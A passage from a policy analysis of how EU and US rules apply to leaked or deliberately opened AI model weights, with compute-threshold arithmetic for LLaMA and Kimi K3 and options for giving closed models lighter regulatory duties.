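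Hedlin starts from the safety risks of open models but recommends a similar policy, that the United States make safer open models a national priority so that it does not leave the field to China. MacCarthy, by contrast, argued in August for extending the government's AI risk review to open models. These positions are partly compatible, because a government could promote American open models and still require testing.

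*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not banned these models or put their developers on the Entity List, despite allegations that the developers had trained on the outputs of American models at large scale. Zhou describes a narrower response of purchasing bans, support for domestic open models, and technical defences by companies such as Anthropic.

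Lawyers have also examined what stronger rules would look like. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, questions whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

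### A leak like LLaMA's and an opening like Kimi K3's

None of these laws existed when LLaMA leaked in 2023, and it would have been too small for them anyway. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

That is about an eighteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, but it would have little reason to do so now.

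Suppose instead that a researcher leaked a model large enough for all three laws to apply. If the developer had signed the Code and learned of the leak on 3 March, as Meta could have in 2023, its first report would be due by 8 March. Its lawyers might argue that a researcher approved to receive the model is not an unauthorised actor, but this argument would have been weak for LLaMA because strangers also used the leaked link to download files directly from Meta's servers. California and New York would require no report unless the leak led to a death or injury, and nobody has linked either to LLaMA.

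With an early report, officials could have learned within a week what had happened and how Meta was responding, though the report would not have brought the files back. Three months after the leak, the two senators who wrote to Meta were still asking how it had chosen its recipients.

The training compute calculation for Kimi K3 uses only the 104 billion parameters active for each token. K3 would pass the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training and California's after about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained K3's predecessor, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably above the EU's threshold and may well be below California's, although later reinforcement learning also counts toward the total. The EU's duties already applied when Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026, but the Commission's enforcement powers only began six days later.

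| Duty | After a leak | After an announced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | Possible; the EU Code does not require an injury | Nothing to report unless something else goes wrong |
| Assess the risk of public weights beforehand | Too late, unless the developer had prepared for a leak | Possible, if testing starts before the service opens |
| Keep the weights secure | Only for versions that did not leak | Until publication, including at hosting partners |
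| Filter requests and close accounts | Only on the developer's own service | Only on the developer's own service |
| Withdraw the model | Only from the developer's own service | Only from the developer's own service |
| Watch for misuse | Through forums, malware and users' reports | Through forums, malware and users' reports |

Leaks and later open releases differ mainly in what the developer can do beforehand, and are nearly the same afterwards. The Code requires signatories to "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary" if its risks become unacceptable. A company whose weights are public can withdraw the model, but it cannot recall the copies other people already have.

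### Conditions for crediting closed release

A regulator might want to go further than the Code and give closed models formally lighter duties, such as fewer tests. How much lighter depends on the chance, *q*, that the weights become public during the period the credit covers. If they do so at the start of that period, the expected risk is:

(1 − *q*) × risk while closed + *q* × risk once public

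Suppose, for illustration, that publication makes a model ten times as risky. If the chance of publication in a year is 1.4%, the more optimistic estimate for famous API-only models, the expected risk is 1.13 times that of a model certain to stay closed. At 14%, the upper bound for the same models, it is about 2.3 times. If the developer has announced that it will open the model, the chance of publication is close to 1 and there is almost no case for a credit.

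One option is to give lighter duties only to developers who protect the weights well. The rule could require defences at a stated level, such as RAND's SL3, and a list of everyone who holds a copy. This would distinguish API-only models from gated ones, which the usual meaning of "closed" does not do.

A regulator can check a company's security without certifying that theft is impossible. It can count copies of the weights, check that two people must approve access to them, and commission a trial break-in, all of which bear on the kinds of leak that have actually happened. Critics can object that regulators still have no reliable way to measure security, because nobody can test the highest levels, companies keep the details secret for good reasons, and an audit may miss the one careless contractor who matters. This objection is harder to answer for attacks by capable states, so the credit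 should not relax any duty that exists because of them. Large companies could afford the paperwork more easily than small ones, but small developers could decline the credit and follow the ordinary rules.

A second possibility is to end the credit when the weights become public, so that the full duties apply from that day, whoever published the file. Regulators would need to decide which files count, since Miqu leaked as a copy with rounded weights and xAI published Grok-1 only as a base model. A workable test is whether the public can download a model with substantially the same dangerous abilities as the closed one.

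This rule would impose the strictest duties just when the developer has lost the power to carry out most of them. After a theft, it would punish the victim, and it might encourage a company to keep quiet about a break-in. The best solution is to require some of the work in advance. A developer that wants the credit could test its model as if the weights were already public, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and keep the results ready. If it lost the credit, it would then update an assessment rather than start one. A company would gain nothing from concealment once a torrent was circulating, but it would still benefit from concealing a secret theft, so theft should be reportable even when nobody has been hurt. Testing in advance would reduce the savings that made the credit attractive, but that seems fair for the most capable models.

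The remaining option is to require an assessment before a planned open release. The developer would notify the regulator in advance, for example at least 20 business days ahead, and hand over the final weights for testing. If the developer trained the model further after the tests, the new version would need to repeat at least some of them.

Requiring developers to submit notice and test results, then wait, before they release a closed model's weights could conflict with the First Amendment in the United States, particularly if officials could refuse permission. The conflict is smaller if no official has a veto, although a court might still object to the compulsory delay. A company could also avoid a rule aimed at closed models by publishing the weights from the start. Applying the same requirement to every sufficiently capable open release would solve this. The main remaining problem is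 enforcement against foreign developers. The EU can act against a company that sells its model in Europe, but it can do little about a file on a server elsewhere, and a developer with no European business may ignore the deadline.

Even with that gap, the third rule would reach more of the known cases than the other two. A security condition would not have affected Grok 2, ERNIE 4.5 or Kimi K3, because their developers published them on purpose. Ending the credit on publication day would have come too late for all three.
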